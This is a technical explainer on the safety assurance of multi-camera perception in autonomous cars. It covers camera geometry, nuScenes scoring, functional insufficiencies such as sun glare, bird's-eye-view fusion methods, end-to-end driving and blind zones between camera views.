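# Safety assurance of multi-camera perception in autonomous driving

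## Cameras around a car and the vocabulary of safety

Many cars that steer and brake by themselves rely mainly on cameras to detect what is around them. Perception is the part of such a system that turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, including where the road runs, what is on it and how fast those things move. Each camera covers only part of the view, and the software has to combine the parts before the car can plan a path. Safety assurance is the work of establishing that the system is safe enough, preferably before it carries passengers or drives near pedestrians. Its vocabulary comes from computer vision, safety engineering and vehicle law, and people in those fields often use similar words for different things.

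### What a camera keeps and what it loses

A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each pixel records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from one direction. It does not record distance, because the projection equation, which links points in space to pixels, maps every point along a given ray to the same pixel. A toy car near the lens can therefore fill the same part of the image as a real car far behind it.

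Unlike cameras, lidar and radar measure distance. Lidar times the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves, and also gets an object's speed from the shift in their frequency. Cameras remain attractive because they are cheap, resolve fine angular detail far away, and pick up traffic lights, signs, brake lights and indicators, as Unger, Gosala and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving*. But software has to infer distance from their images, for instance from an object's familiar size or from where its wheels touch the road. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, list changes in light, occlusion (one thing hiding another) and errors in estimated depth as the weak points of camera-based methods.

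A single camera also covers only its field of view, the angular region it can image. A wider lens covers more but spreads the same pixels over a larger angle. A sensor 1,600 pixels wide has about 23 pixels per degree behind a 70° lens and about 15 behind a 110° lens. With the wider lens, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 m away spans about 8 pixels instead of 13. So designers use several cameras. According to Unger and colleagues, a typical set combines several pinhole cameras, which have ordinary lenses, with four fisheye cameras, whose very wide lenses suit viewing the area close to the car.

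To combine the images, the software needs each camera's intrinsics and extrinsics. The intrinsics are optical parameters, such as focal length and lens distortion, that determine which direction, relative to the camera, each pixel corresponds to. The extrinsics are the camera's position and orientation on the car. With both, the software can map a pixel to a ray, such as one that leaves the left door pillar and points slightly backwards. These parameters don't give the object's distance along the ray.

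### Three camera layouts

The camera layout that most researchers know is from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset recorded with two small electric Renaults in Boston and Singapore. Each car carried six cameras. The five at the front and sides have a 70° field of view and point 55° apart, so neighbours overlap by about 15°. The rear camera covers 110° and overlaps by about 20° with the camera on either side. These overlaps are narrow, and they are calculated as if all six cameras were at one point, although they are mounted apart. The cars also carried a lidar and five radars, but many researchers use only the images.

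Tesla dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors in a move to cameras alone that dates to 2021, according to InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'*. *Cameras*, a page of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual, lists eight on the outside: two at the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender, one above the grille and one above the rear number plate. A ninth watches the driver. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, also uses only cameras, according to the French-language article *L'approche hétérodoxe d'Elon Musk en matière de robotaxis mise à l'épreuve*. *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026) reported that it had joined Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin by early September 2026.

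Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses more cameras and also relies on lidar and radar. Waymo (2024) introduced its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views out to 500 m. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number of cameras to a 17-megapixel sensor, and says that lidar and radar let the system continue to perceive its surroundings where a camera's view is limited. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported that in August 2026 the company opened its Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

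Camera count is a poor way to compare these designs. The nuScenes cameras have 1.4 megapixels each, about a twelfth of Waymo's, so a detection range measured on nuScenes images doesn't indicate how far a Waymo camera can detect objects. The designs differ more in what they can fall back on when an image is bad. A Waymo van has other kinds of sensor. A Model Y and a Cybercab both have their other cameras, but the Cybercab has no driver on board.

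### How researchers score a detector

Published results on camera perception rely heavily on nuScenes, which *OmniScene* (2025) still treats as a standard benchmark. It consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours. Human annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object twice per second of recording if at least one lidar or radar point had landed on it. Caesar and colleagues picked interesting scenes, with busy junctions, construction sites, rare vehicles, or people stepping into the road. About a fifth of the scenes contain rain, and an eighth were recorded at night.

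A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence. In scoring, a box matches a real object of the same class if their centres are close enough together on the ground. Caesar and colleagues repeat the scoring with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. They chose centre distance over the older test, which measures how much the two boxes overlap, because a slightly displaced box around a pedestrian may not overlap the pedestrian at all. Under the overlap test, the camera methods they compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles.

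Suppose there are three cars, A, B and C, and the detector reports two boxes. The first box, with confidence 0.9, lies 0.3 m from the centre of A, so it is a hit. The second, with confidence 0.6, lies 1.5 m from the centre of C, so it is misplaced. The detector reports no box for B, so B is a miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that are matched by a box.

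| Matching distance | Box near A | Box near C | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m and 1 m | match | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.26 |
| 2 m and 4 m | match | match | 1 | 2/3 | 0.63 |

The last column gives the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by adding boxes in decreasing order of confidence. The nuScenes version removes the area below 10% on either axis and rescales the rest. At the strict distances, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 1/3, which gives (1/3 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.26. This figure would have been lower if the detector had been more confident about the misplaced box than about the good one. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the results over the four distances and all object classes. With cars as the only class, it is 0.44 here.

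mAP ignores speed and heading. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) therefore adds five errors, measured only on boxes that match at 2 m: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{\text{5 errors}} \big(1 - \min(1, \text{error})\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the two matched boxes are off by 0.9 m on average. The official procedure averages over recall levels and would give a somewhat different number. If the other four errors are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum of one minus each error is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.1, and NDS is 0.53.

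A score of 0.53 would be respectable for a camera system, but this detector missed one car in three. The score would be the same whether car B was parked 40 m behind or braking directly ahead. The cap on each error also hides large differences, since speed errors of 1.5 m/s and 15 m/s both earn zero.

The separate errors are often more informative than the total. In the first nuScenes results, the best camera method, MonoDIS, had almost the same mAP as a lidar method called PointPillars (30.4% against 30.5%) but a much lower NDS (38.4% against 45.3%). Caesar and colleagues trace most of the gap to errors in position (74 cm against 52 cm) and speed (1.55 m/s against 0.32 m/s). This is roughly what one would expect from a sensor that does not record distance. Camera methods have improved a good deal since. *OmniScene* reports an NDS of 0.525 for SparseDrive, which works from camera images,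 with errors of 57 cm in position and 0.26 m/s in speed. These figures come from a different portion of the dataset, so the comparison is loose, but the drop in speed error is too large for that difference to explain.

### Who is driving, and where

How much an undetected car matters depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching the road. In driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of six levels, 0 to 5, and uses the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system prompts them.

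The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer features at several levels. The feature's design determines its level, regardless of how people use it. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is negligent, but is still the driver.

Tesla's most advanced feature for private cars can be used on any type of road, including city streets, and handles junctions, roundabouts and lane changes. It is still driver assistance, and its manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells owners that they are driving at all times and must be ready to take over. A good record under supervision is evidence about the system and the driver together. It is much weaker evidence of how the same cameras and software would perform alone, because some errors would have led to crashes if the driver had not taken the wheel.

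The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A developer can make its task easier by narrowing the ODD, for example to one district in dry weather. But the car then has to recognise when it is about to leave the ODD, and some conditions are hard to exclude. A taxi service can suspend operations in heavy snow, but avoiding every street that faces the setting sun would be impractical.

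### A camera in perfect order that cannot image into the sun

Perception software can fail to detect a pedestrian even when the car's camera is clean, correctly aimed and meets every figure on its data sheet. For example, the car may be heading west in the evening, with the sun just above the road and a pedestrian crossing ahead. The pixels around the sun all reach their maximum reading, so differences in brightness disappear there. Light scattered inside the lens washes out a wider area, including the part of the image where the pedestrian is. A shorter exposure would reduce the glare but turn anything in shadow black.

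A mechanic would find no defect in the camera, and a new one of the same model would produce the same white patch in low sun. Safety engineers therefore distinguish faults from functional insufficiencies. A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, such as a dead sensor or crashed camera firmware. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that can cause harm even though nothing is broken, such as the inability to image into low sun.

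Low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), the triggering condition combines with an operational situation to create the scenario in which the vehicle behaves hazardously. The operational situation matters because the same glare harms nobody on an empty road.

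Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists direct sun, along with rain, snow and fog, among the conditions that can significantly degrade performance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving an ADS, gives camera glare from low sunlight as an example of a critical scenario. The regulation also uses its own terms for the two kinds of hazard. "Functional safety" concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, including missed detections.

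ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard on hazards caused by insufficient design, separates insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it omits the requirement that the car detect pedestrians against a low sun. If the requirement is specified but the camera cannot meet it, the insufficiency is one of performance.

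*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor problems, treats hardware, software and calibration problems mainly as faults and puts environmental problems in the other category. Some problems, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which later condenses, belong to both categories. A camera that drifts out of alignment with age may count as either, depending on the safety analysis.

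The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can look for a fault with self-tests, then repair the part or switch to a spare. But a camera facing the sun can pass a self-test, and an identical spare pointing the same way would be just as dazzled. Dealing with glare requires a different sensor, a different design or a narrower ODD, and someone has to discover the problem first. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) notes that hazardous scenarios may be unknown when the analysis starts. Low sun is already well known, so the concern is conditions that engineers have not yet identified.

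### Meeting the specification, having the right one, and holding an approval

"The system has passed its tests" can mean at least three things. Verification is checking whether the software and hardware meet their specification. Validation is checking whether that specification, and the system built to it, are adequate for the road. Approval is an authority's decision that a type of vehicle may be sold or used.

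Suppose a specification requires the car to detect a pedestrian at 50 m in daylight, with the sun at least 15° above the horizon. Engineers run ten thousand such tests and the car passes them all, so verification has succeeded. The car then operates in a city whose main avenue runs east to west, where the sun is below 15° for part of many clear evenings. The car is unsafe on that avenue, even though the test results are correct, because the specification left out low sun. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the omission.

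An authority may or may not catch the omission. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer has to document that its system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and the approval authority or its technical service assesses the system against the regulation's requirements. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk, for occupants and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations within the ODD. An approval therefore records that an authority applied particular rules to the evidence it had. The approval is still valid if the manufacturer and the authority both overlooked the low sun, but it makes the pedestrian no safer. Where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a car can lawfully go on sale before any authority has examined its cameras.

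## How several images become one model of the scene

Perception software has to convert between the pixels of each camera image and the metres that the car's planning software uses, then combine the results from all the cameras. It usually does this in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid seen from above and centred on the car. Since about 2020, researchers have mostly used a neural network for this conversion, a program whose numerical settings are learned from examples. Their methods differ mainly in how they make up for the fact that a camera doesn't record distance.

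### From metres to pixels, and why not back

Finding the pixel that belongs to a known point in space is the easy direction. One equation does it:

$$s\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix} = K\,[R\,|\,t]\,X$$

Here X is the point's position relative to the car, with a 1 appended so that the matrices multiply. The extrinsics R and t rotate and shift the point into the camera's own frame. The intrinsics K convert the result to pixels. The number s is the distance from the lens to the point along the camera's axis, and dividing by it gives the pixel coordinates u and v.

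Take a level, forward-facing camera 1.5 m above the road, with the 1,600 × 900 pixels and 70° lens of a nuScenes front camera. Its focal length is about 1,143 pixels, and the centre of its image is at (800, 450). A pedestrian stands 20 m ahead of the camera and 4 m to the right. A button on the pedestrian's coat is 1 m above the road, which puts it half a metre below the lens:

$$u = 800 + 1143\cdot\tfrac{4}{20} \approx 1029, \qquad v = 450 + 1143\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{20} \approx 479$$

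A point 40 m ahead, 8 m to the right and 1 m below the lens lands on the same pixel, because all three numbers have doubled and the fractions are unchanged. The equation therefore has no inverse, as Reiher, Lampe and Eckstein point out in *A Sim2Real Deep Learning Approach for the Transformation of Images* (2020). To get from the pixel back to the button, the software needs s from another source.

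### Assuming that the road is flat

The oldest remedy is inverse perspective mapping, which treats everything in the image as lying on a flat road. The height of every point is then known, which removes one unknown from the equation and leaves a 3 × 3 matrix that can be inverted. The pedestrian's shoes appear at v ≈ 536, and the inverted equation correctly places them 20 m ahead.

The method wrongly places the coat button 60 m ahead, where the button's ray would meet the road if it continued through the pedestrian. The pedestrian's head is higher than the lens, so its ray never meets the road. Seen from above, the pedestrian appears as a streak that starts at the shoes and extends away from the car. If the road rises by half a metre over the 20 m between the car and the pedestrian, the method places even the shoes too far away, at 30 m.

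Many cars use this method for the top-down picture on the parking display. A driver can make sense of the streaks, but Unger and colleagues consider the distortion too severe for automated driving. Reiher, Lampe and Eckstein measured how much it reduces accuracy in a simulated town, using a car with four wide-angle cameras. They scored each method by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes such as road, car and person. The flat-road method scored 30% and their best network scored 72%. The roads and buildings were the same in training and testing, which probably raised the network's score.

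When Reiher and colleagues removed the flat-road transformation from inside the network, the score fell to 46%. The transformation had provided a useful rough estimate of where each pixel belongs on the ground, even though it was wrong for anything with height. *GenMapping* (2024) still uses the method to build maps of the road, where the flat-road assumption is reasonable because lane markings lie on the surface.

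### Lift-Splat-Shoot: a range of distances for every pixel

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, had a network estimate the distance, without forcing it to settle on one value. Its first part turns each image into features, lists of numbers that describe what is at a pixel and around it. For every pixel the network outputs a feature **c** and a set of probabilities α, one for each distance from 4 to 45 m in steps of 1 m. The "lift" step places a copy of the feature at every distance along the pixel's ray, scaled by the probability of that distance:

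$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

Philion and Fidler trained the system to mark vehicles, drivable road and lanes, but it would process a pedestrian the same way. Suppose the network gives a pixel showing the pedestrian's coat button a probability of 0.6 of being at 20 m and 0.2 each of being at 19 m and 21 m. The system then uses the camera parameters to place the strongest copy of the pixel's features 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right, with two weaker copies a metre nearer and a metre farther away.

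In the "splat" step, the software places all these copies on a grid of 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and adds up the copies in each cell. It ignores height, so the features of the pedestrian's shoes, coat and head are added together in the same few cells. It also ignores which camera a feature came from, so if the front-right camera also captures the pedestrian, its features are added to the same cells. A second network then processes the grid much as it would an image and marks what each cell contains.

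At dusk, the first network might assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two distances, 20 m and 27 m. The grid would then contain the pedestrian's feature at half strength in two places, the second one 5.4 m to the right, and the second network would have to use the surroundings to determine which position is correct. If the probabilities are equal at all distances, the feature spreads evenly along the whole ray.

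Philion and Fidler trained the network without giving it true distances. Training compared the finished grid with a correct one and adjusted all the settings, including those that produce the probabilities, to reduce the difference. The system can therefore learn distances that are useful for the grid without a lidar, but training does little to correct distance errors that don't affect how well the grid matches the labels. The system also used small images of 352 × 128 pixels, in which the pedestrian at 20 m would be about 6 pixels wide and 21 high. The small images helped it run fast, at 35 updates per second on a desktop graphics card.

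The lifting step is still in use. *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2025) lists several recent networks built on it and examines how errors spread from the image to the three-dimensional result.

### Object queries: starting from possible objects

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *DETR3D* that a detector that relies on estimated distances adds its own errors to those in the estimates. They instead started from possible objects in 3D and found the corresponding pixels, which only requires the simpler calculation of projecting 3D points into the images.

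DETR3D starts with a fixed set of object queries, lists of numbers that each stand for one possible object. A small network turns each query into a 3D reference point, a provisional centre for that object. The software projects the point into all six images and ignores any image where the point falls outside the frame. It then averages the features at the projected point in the remaining images and adds the average to the query. Information passes between the queries through attention, which computes a mix of the other queries' features, weighted by their content. The cycle runs six times, and each query ends as a box with a class or as "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so the detector needs no extra step to delete duplicate boxes.

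*PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identified a weakness in the sampling. The software reads features only at the reference point, so if that point is slightly off, it may read the features of the wall beside the pedestrian. PETR therefore puts the geometry into the image features. For each pixel, the software calculates 64 positions along the ray, converts their coordinates into a position code and adds the code to the pixel's feature. A query can then draw on every pixel of every image. Pixels at the left edge of the front image get codes similar to those at the right edge of the front-left image, which links the two views.

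The 64 positions are candidates that stay the same whatever is in front of the camera, so the network still has to infer from the image which one applies. On nuScenes, with full-size images and comparable networks, PETR reached an NDS of 44.2%, slightly above DETR3D's 43.4%. PETR's practical appeal was that the software can calculate the position codes in advance. Engineers continue to adapt it. *FQ-PETR* (2025), for example, converts its calculations to low-precision numbers.

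### BEVFormer: grid cells with a memory

*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the grid but fills it in the opposite direction from Lift-Splat-Shoot. Each cell has its own query, which the software uses to look up image features for that cell. The grid has 200 × 200 cells, each 0.512 m wide, and reaches 51.2 m from the car in each direction.

For the cell that contains the pedestrian, the software sets up four points, one above another, at heights between −5 and 3 m, and projects them into the images with the projection equation. Only the front camera covers this cell, and all four points fall in pixel column 1,029 of its image. The software samples a few features near each point and computes their weighted sum. The network has learned to predict the weights and the offsets of the samples from the point. Some of the samples land on the pedestrian's coat, so the cell receives the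 features of a pedestrian.

The cell 40 m ahead and 8 m to the right may do the same, because it lies along the same line of sight and its four points fall in the same pixel column. BEVFormer doesn't explicitly estimate distance, but the ambiguity remains. Philion and Fidler had criticised an older method for giving every cell along a ray the same feature, regardless of the object's distance. BEVFormer's weights can differ from cell to cell, so it can learn to favour the nearer cell when, say, the pedestrian's shoes meet the road at the right height in the image. Whether it does so for an unusual pedestrian depends on the training data.

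The memory comes from the previous grid. Suppose that grid is half a second old and the car is moving at 10 m/s. The software shifts the old grid by 5 m so that kerbs and parked cars line up with their current positions. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s has moved 0.75 m, between one and two cells. A second attention step samples the shifted grid around each cell and picks up the pedestrian's old features slightly to one side. This offset contains information about speed that a single set of images lacks. If a van then hides the pedestrian from the cameras, the old grid still contains the pedestrian's features.

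Li and colleagues tested the value of this memory by removing it. The average speed error on the nuScenes validation scenes rose from 0.39 to 0.80 m/s, and NDS fell from 51.7% to 44.8%. For objects that were at most 40% visible, recall was more than six percentage points higher with memory. The memory therefore helps most with estimating speed and detecting mostly hidden objects, which are hard to do from a single image.

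The full version managed only 1.7 updates per second on a data-centre graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 8 m between updates. Li and colleagues simplified the grid step, which cut its time from 130 to 7 milliseconds but lowered the NDS by 3.9 points. The total time hardly improved, because the network that extracts image features needed almost 400 milliseconds by itself. The published accuracy is for the slow version, so a car maker that fits a faster one can't assume the same figures.

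### Merging features or merging boxes

Lift-Splat-Shoot, DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer all combine information from the cameras before identifying what is in the scene. Engineers call this early fusion. In late fusion, a separate detector processes each image, and the software then merges the resulting bounding boxes.

Late fusion is simple, but it needs a rule for deciding when two boxes represent the same object. Suppose the car is now within 8 m of the pedestrian, who appears in both the front and front-right images. One detector puts the person at 8 m and the other at 9.5 m. If the rule merges boxes less than 1 m apart, the planner receives two pedestrians. With a limit of 2 m it receives one, but the rule would also merge two people walking side by side.

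A network can learn to handle such cases if it receives both images at once. Philion and Fidler object to late fusion mainly because its hand-written merging step prevents this learning, since training can't pass corrections back through that step to the detectors. Unger and colleagues add that a lorry often spans several images, so separate detectors each have to recognise a fragment, while an early-fusion network receives all the parts together. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of early fusion was especially large where camera views overlap.

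Early fusion needs far more memory and computing power, and developers often compensate with a coarser grid. A person seen from above covers less than one half-metre cell, and Unger and colleagues consider cells of that size too coarse for city driving. They also describe a method with 7.5 cm cells, but it is too slow for time-critical use. Early fusion also makes it much harder for a tester to tell which camera was responsible for a missed pedestrian, because the software has already added the cameras' features together. After late fusion, an engineer can still look up what each camera's detector reported.

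### Occupancy grids and objects without a name

Detectors that output boxes also need a list of classes. The nuScenes detection task has ten. A mattress that has fallen off a van belongs to none of them, so a detector that learns only those ten is not trained to report it.

An occupancy grid deals with this by describing space instead of objects. It divides the surroundings into small cubes, and a network predicts whether each cube is free or occupied, and what occupies it. The grid in *CVT-Occ* (2024) covers 80 × 80 m of ground to a height of 6.4 m, using 640,000 cubes with 0.4 m sides. The pedestrian would fill a column four or five cubes high.

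*Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark for such networks, labels some cubes as occupied by an object of unknown type, such as a dustbin, a shopping cart or a flying banner. The software can group neighbouring unknown cubes into an object, and the planner can steer around it even though its type is unknown. Occupancy grids also preserve more of an object's shape than boxes do, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes. A single box around a crane lorry either cuts off the arm or marks the empty space beneath it as occupied.

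This is an advantage over boxes, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will detect a strange object. The network has learned from examples what occupied space looks like in an image, and a mattress lying flat on grey asphalt may look like road. The usual scores don't help much in judging this risk. *CVT-Occ* reports an average over classes that counts only cubes visible to the cameras. The average leaves out motorcycles because the data contain too few motorcycle cubes, so it can't be used to judge performance on them.

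*LegoOcc++* (2026) goes further and is "open-vocabulary", meaning its labels are not limited to a fixed list. For street scenes, it learns without hand-made occupancy labels and works from six images taken at one moment. But its street-scene test uses 15 fixed categories, so the score is little evidence of how well it handles other objects. Other recent work aims at efficiency. Most of the 640,000 cubes contain only air, and several methods described in *PanoBench* (2026) store only the occupied parts, as soft-edged blobs or a set of points.

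Occupancy grids are also used in cars on the road. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot now enables the car to perceive space around it* reported that Tesla had introduced them in its driver assistance.

### What is in use in 2026

The bird's-eye-view grid is still the standard in research on camera-based detection. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras*, call it the dominant approach, as Gong and colleagues did a year earlier. Liu and Shen represent its three main families with descendants of Lift-Splat-Shoot, BEVFormer and PETR, so the mechanisms of those models are still in use even though their original scores are out of date.

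Liu and Shen also point out that most of these methods are designed for ordinary lenses, like those used in nuScenes, and don't account for the fisheye lenses on production cars. A fisheye lens bends the image so strongly that the projection equation needs extra terms. When Liu and Shen adapted the three designs to a dataset with both kinds of lens, PETR's worked best. A ranking obtained on nuScenes may therefore not hold for a particular car.

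Driving systems have changed more than detectors have. In a modular system, perception produces a description of the scene and a separate planner acts on it. An end-to-end network takes in images and outputs a path or control commands, and it learns mostly by imitating recorded driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an industry-wide shift to end-to-end systems. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched in 2024, first for city driving and then, in late September, for motorways. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the company trains one network from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as developers of similar systems.

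Some of these networks contain nothing resembling a map of the surroundings. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a network that compresses the images from all cameras and several moments into a few "scene tokens". These are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training, and no token corresponds to a particular place or object. Other networks still use a grid or object queries internally. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists grids, occupancy, queries and tokens among current designs.

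*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses perception networks to train the driving network, but not while the car drives. One ready-made network labels parts of the image as road, vehicle, sky and so on, which helps the driving network suppress the background. A second compares scenes by their detected objects and planned paths, and trains the driving network to represent similar situations in similar ways. With the second, the score of a leading driving network called DrivoR rose from 46.3 to 47.7 on a simulated test that starts the car slightly off its normal path.

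The reason for suppressing the background matters more here than the modest gain. A network trained on limited driving data can pick up accidental clues, such as a building that happens to stand where drivers slow down. Blanking out the sky and buildings at a later stage doesn't solve this because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the attention steps have by then mixed information from the whole image into the features of every part. For the same reason, an assessor who finds a strong signal at a pedestrian's position can't conclude that it came from the pedestrian.

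A system trained end to end can still have intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses "end-to-end" for a way of training, which also works for a system made of several parts. Lift-Splat-Shoot had a version of this kind in 2020. Its "shoot" step scored 1,000 possible paths by adding up the values of the grid cells each one crossed on a cost map, which an engineer could look at. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's driverless cars, which also carry lidar and radar, have a system that learns end to end but still outputs objects and road layout as it drives.

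### What an assessor loses without a scene model

To test the requirement to detect a pedestrian at 50 m in a modular system, a tester can compare the list of detected objects with the people who were there. If the car fails to brake, the same list shows whether perception missed the pedestrian or the planner responded badly. An end-to-end network that outputs only a path produces no detections to check against the requirement. The tester can check whether the car slowed down, but it may have slowed for a zebra crossing rather than the pedestrian.

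Evidence also accumulates more slowly when testers have only the car's path. Suppose a car passes 10,000 pedestrians during a test programme and its perception misses 100 of them, but only one of those 100 steps into the road. A tester with access to the detections has 100 errors to study and can check whether they cluster at dusk or near the edge of an image. With only the car's path, the tester has one incident, because the other 99 people stayed on the pavement and the car drove past them as it should have.

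Developers can recover part of this information. According to a summary of a Tesla talk posted by Merritt, engineers can have the company's network output occupancy, objects and traffic lights for debugging, but these outputs don't drive the car. They are useful for finding faults but are weaker evidence of safety, because the network could mark a pedestrian correctly on the debugging display while the part that chooses the path doesn't use that information. To rule this out, a tester would have to show that removing only the pedestrian from the scene changes the path.

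Waymo's engineers can check the object list directly, which Understanding AI presents as one of the company's reasons for keeping separate components. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. A Waymo executive told Axios that such systems don't meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. The Axios article gives no test results to support this, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour its own head start. The argument about inspection is still sound, but it doesn't establish that an inspectable system crashes less often.

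The form of the output also makes some difference. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that steering and pedal commands are hard to interpret, whereas a planned path can go through a separate check before the car follows it. Waymo's onboard check can reject a path that breaks physical limits or risks a collision. But to predict a collision with a pedestrian, the checker needs its own scene model that includes the pedestrian's position, and in a car with only cameras that model has to come from the same images. Glare that causes the driving network to miss the pedestrian may therefore cause the checker to do the same.

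## Where one camera's view ends and the next begins

A pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car usually appears whole in a single image, but one beside the front wheel may appear in two images, only partly in one, or in none. Camera detectors do worse at the boundaries between views than elsewhere. The people and vehicles there are often close to the car, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

An overlap region is the space that two adjacent cameras both image. A blind region is space near the car that lies outside every camera's field of view. Both depend on the camera layout, so engineers can draw them on a plan of the car before it is built. Truncation occurs when the edge of an image cuts off part of an object. It differs from occlusion, in which something else blocks the camera's view of the object, and the truncated part may be fully visible in the next camera's image. Handoff occurs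 when a tracked object moves from one camera's view to another's and the system continues to track it as the same object.

At close range, truncation is hard to avoid. A parked car 4.5 m long spans about 74° when seen from 3 m away. The side cameras in nuScenes have a 70° field of view, so none of them could fit the whole car into one image, even with the car centered.

### A wedge that neither camera covers

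The overlaps of 15° and 20° in nuScenes leave out the distance between the cameras. Close to the car, that distance matters.

Suppose two cameras are 1 m apart on the side of a car. The rear edge of the front camera's view and the front edge of the rear camera's view lean towards each other and converge at 16°. Until these two edges cross, the space between them is in neither view. If the layout is symmetrical, this space is a triangle with a base of b = 1 m and an angle of γ = 16° at its tip, and its depth is

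$$h = \frac{b/2}{\tan(\gamma/2)} = \frac{0.5}{\tan 8^\circ} \approx 3.6\ \text{m}$$

The two cameras' views overlap by 16° here, but the overlap starts 3.6 m from the car. Closer in, there is a wedge between the views that neither camera sees, and adding up the angles doesn't reveal it. Halfway out, the wedge is still half a metre wide, which is enough for a standing person. With a 10° overlap it would be 5.7 m deep, and if the edges of the views were parallel it would never close. Moving the cameras closer together or fitting wider lenses makes the wedge shallower.

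A similar gap lies below the image. The level camera from the projection example is 1.5 m above the road, and the nearest road surface in its image is 3.8 m ahead. At a distance of 2 m, its view starts 0.7 m above the road, so a standing adult would appear without lower legs and a person lying on the road wouldn't appear at all.

### A twentieth of a second in both views

Suppose two cameras on the same side of a car are almost at the same point, and their views overlap by 10° straight out from the side. The car drives at 10 m/s past a person standing 3 m to that side. At that distance the overlap is 2 × 3 × tan 5° ≈ 0.52 m wide, so the person is in both views for about 0.05 s. A camera that takes 20 images per second captures the person in the overlap once.

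If the cameras are 1 m apart, with the same 10° between their edges, the person is inside the blind wedge instead and spends about 0.05 s in neither view. A pedestrian hardly moves in that time, so the gap does little harm if the software links what the cameras captured before and after it. The blind wedge is more dangerous when the car is still, because a child can stay inside it until the car pulls away.

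The short crossing time also limits how useful nuScenes is for evaluating handoff. Its labels are half a second apart, so the chance that one falls while this person is in the overlap is only about one in ten. Objects that are far away or travelling alongside the car stay in the overlap much longer, so they dominate any score for the region.

### What can go wrong at the boundary

A cyclist overtaking the car on the left passes from the rear-left camera's view into the front-left camera's view. For a moment, one image shows the rider's back and the rear wheel, and the other shows the handlebars and front wheel. If each half gets a confidence of 0.3 and the planner ignores everything below 0.4, it misses the cyclist just as the bicycle draws level with the driver's door.

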